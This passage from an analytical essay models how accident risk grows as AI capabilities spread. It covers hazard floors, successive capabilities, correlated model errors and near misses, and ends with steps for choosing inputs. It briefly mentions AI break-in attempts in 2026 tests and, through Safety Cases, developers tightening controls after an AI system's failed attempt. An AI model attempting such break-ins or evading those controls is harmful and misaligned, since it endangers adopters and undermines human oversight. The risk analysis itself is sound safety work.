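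A floor on the hazard can also make a falling accident rate rise again. Suppose the hazard starts at 1%, its removable part halves every six months, and the number of holders doubles every year. The removable part shrinks faster than the number of holders grows (λ > g), yet the accident rate falls for only 19 months, to about 60% of its starting level. It then rises, and exceeds its starting level after a little over three years.

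Studies of human error suggest that such floors exist. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that inexperienced people typically make about twice as many errors as experienced ones, and that error rates hardly fall after the first six months. In one study it cites, people with more spreadsheet experience inspected spreadsheets faster but found no more of the errors. A person who approves an AI agent's actions might likewise get faster without catching more mistakes.

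Aviation has not reached a floor yet. Arnold Barnett, who led the research that MIT News describes, finds that the risk is still falling by about 7% a year. The two findings are compatible because airlines do not rely only on the same people becoming more careful at the same task, but also get better aircraft, warning systems and rules. An AI adopter's floor therefore depends on whether someone keeps improving the system around its staff. For a failure that leaves no trace until it is serious, f may be close to the original hazard.

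### Adding successive capabilities

The 28% covers a single capability. If three appear in turn and each spreads in the same way, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.72^3 ≈ 62%

The combined risk from three discounted capabilities is almost the same as the undiscounted risk from one. After ten discounted capabilities, it would be 96%. Late adoption still helps, since three undiscounted capabilities would give 95%, but the combined risk keeps growing with each new capability.

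The starting hazard of each new capability makes a large difference.

| Starting hazard of the second and third capabilities | Chance of an accident across all three |
|---|---|
| 1% each, like the first | 62% |
| 0.55% each, because half the lessons carry over | 50% |
| Half that of the capability before | 43% |
| Twice that of the capability before | 90% |

If the starting hazard keeps halving, even an endless series of capabilities produces a total risk of only about 48%. If it stays constant or rises, an accident eventually becomes almost certain.

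Gan assumes that the danger rises with capability. In the full-speed scenario, three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only the last three of 18 months. The assumption concerns systems far beyond today's, but it is a reason to try the bottom row of the table as well as the more reassuring ones.

### When holders fail together

So far the holders' accidents have been independent. Real holders share models, software and contractors. Engineers often handle shared causes with the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen cover in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. A fraction β of each holder's hazard p comes from a cause that strikes every holder at once, and the rest is separate. The chance of at least one accident among n holders is then

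1 − (1 − βp) × (1 − (1 − β)p)^n

Each of the 80 latecomers has a hazard of 0.25%. If their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 18%. If half of each latecomer's hazard comes from a cause they all share, that chance drops to about 10%. The expected number of accidents is still 0.2, because there is a 1-in-800 chance that all 80 have one together. Whether the shared hazard is better depends on whether 80 simultaneous accidents do more harm than 80 separate ones.

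Different models' errors are probably less independent than they appear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

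The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got none.

Computer programs show a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Combining five of them by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as combining independent programs would have. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82.

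Some of this agreement is harmless, because a weak applicant should fail everywhere and an unlikely event surprises every forecaster. A shared wrong answer in a test also does not translate directly into β for accidents. Still, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reasonably warns that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is. Outsiders often cannot see the other links either. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the shared contractor declined in August 2026 to say whether its fault had affected other clients. Google confirmed its own cases the following month.

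Accidents can also be linked because people react to them. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n for AI systems within one developer's deployment, partly because the developer may see a failed attempt and tighten its controls before the next one. Such reactions can prevent the first accident only if a near miss comes before it. If a hundred holders each have a 1% chance of an accident, and the first accident leads to a fix that prevents any more, the expected number of accidents falls from 1 to 0.63, but the chance of at least one is still 63%.

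Suppose instead that near misses are nine times as common as accidents, and that the first event of either kind leads everyone to fix the fault. The chance of an accident before the fix is then 10%. If people act on only half of the near misses, the chance rises to about 18%. When separate companies use the system, near misses at one company reduce the risk at others only to the extent that they are disclosed.

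### Harm per accident

If backups and response plans halve the harm from each latecomer's accident, total expected harm in the example falls by 31%, while the chance of an accident stays at 28%.

Weather disasters show that harm and frequency can change very differently. The World Meteorological Organization's *Weather-related disasters increase over past 50 years* (2021) reports that recorded disasters rose fivefold between 1970 and 2019, partly because reporting improved. Deaths fell almost threefold, thanks to early warnings and better disaster management, so deaths per recorded disaster fell by more than 90%. Economic losses rose sevenfold, so the average recorded disaster became about 40% more costly. Defences that save lives may do little to protect property, so anyone calculating combined risk has to specify which harm they are measuring.

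Averages can also hide the worst cases. Suppose 99 out of 100 accidents each do one unit of harm and the remaining one does 1,000. Defences that remove 90% of the harm from the ordinary accidents reduce expected harm by only about 8%. For an irreversible catastrophe, the chance that it happens even once matters most.

### Choosing the inputs

A reader can adapt the example to a particular case in seven steps.

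1. Choose one capability, one kind of accident and one period.
2. Use the measured lag to set the arrival dates. For hosts, start with a single wave about six months after the first public release, and try four and eight months.
3. Estimate the first holders' hazard from incidents under similar conditions. Break-in rates in the 2026 tests ranged from about one run in 23,500 to attempts in 8% of runs, so try several values.
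4. Choose a halving time according to what reaches the adopter. Deployers of a closed model get the provider's corrections, so theirs can be shorter than that of hosts. Allow only a small reduction for outside defences in the first year, and none at all for failures that nobody would notice.
5. If the starting hazard describes experienced holders, multiply a newcomer's hazard by one to four for its first months. Doubling it for the 95 later holders raises the example's total from 28% to 45%.
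6. Add a floor, then repeat the calculation for each new capability, with a starting hazard that reflects how many lessons carry over.
7. Separate shared causes from independent ones, and multiply by harm only at the end.

The easiest mistake is to count the discount for better safeguards twice. A hazard estimated from late adopters' own accidents already includes the benefit of those safeguards, so halving the latecomers' 0.25% again wrongly lowers the total from 28% to 20%. The same error occurs if a halving time already includes people's reactions to near misses and the calculation subtracts those reactions separately.

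Measuring the lag and the halving time from different starting points causes a similar error. If the lag starts when the first developer finishes training but the halving time starts at release, the calculation lowers late adopters' estimated risk for months in which nobody outside the developer could learn anything.

Treating a new capability as if it were as old as the oldest similar one is a harder mistake to spot. In the example, risk halves every six months, so a new model's six-month-old abilities should count as twice as safe as at their first release. If a host has used AI agents for two years and applies four halvings instead of one, those abilities will look 16 times safer.
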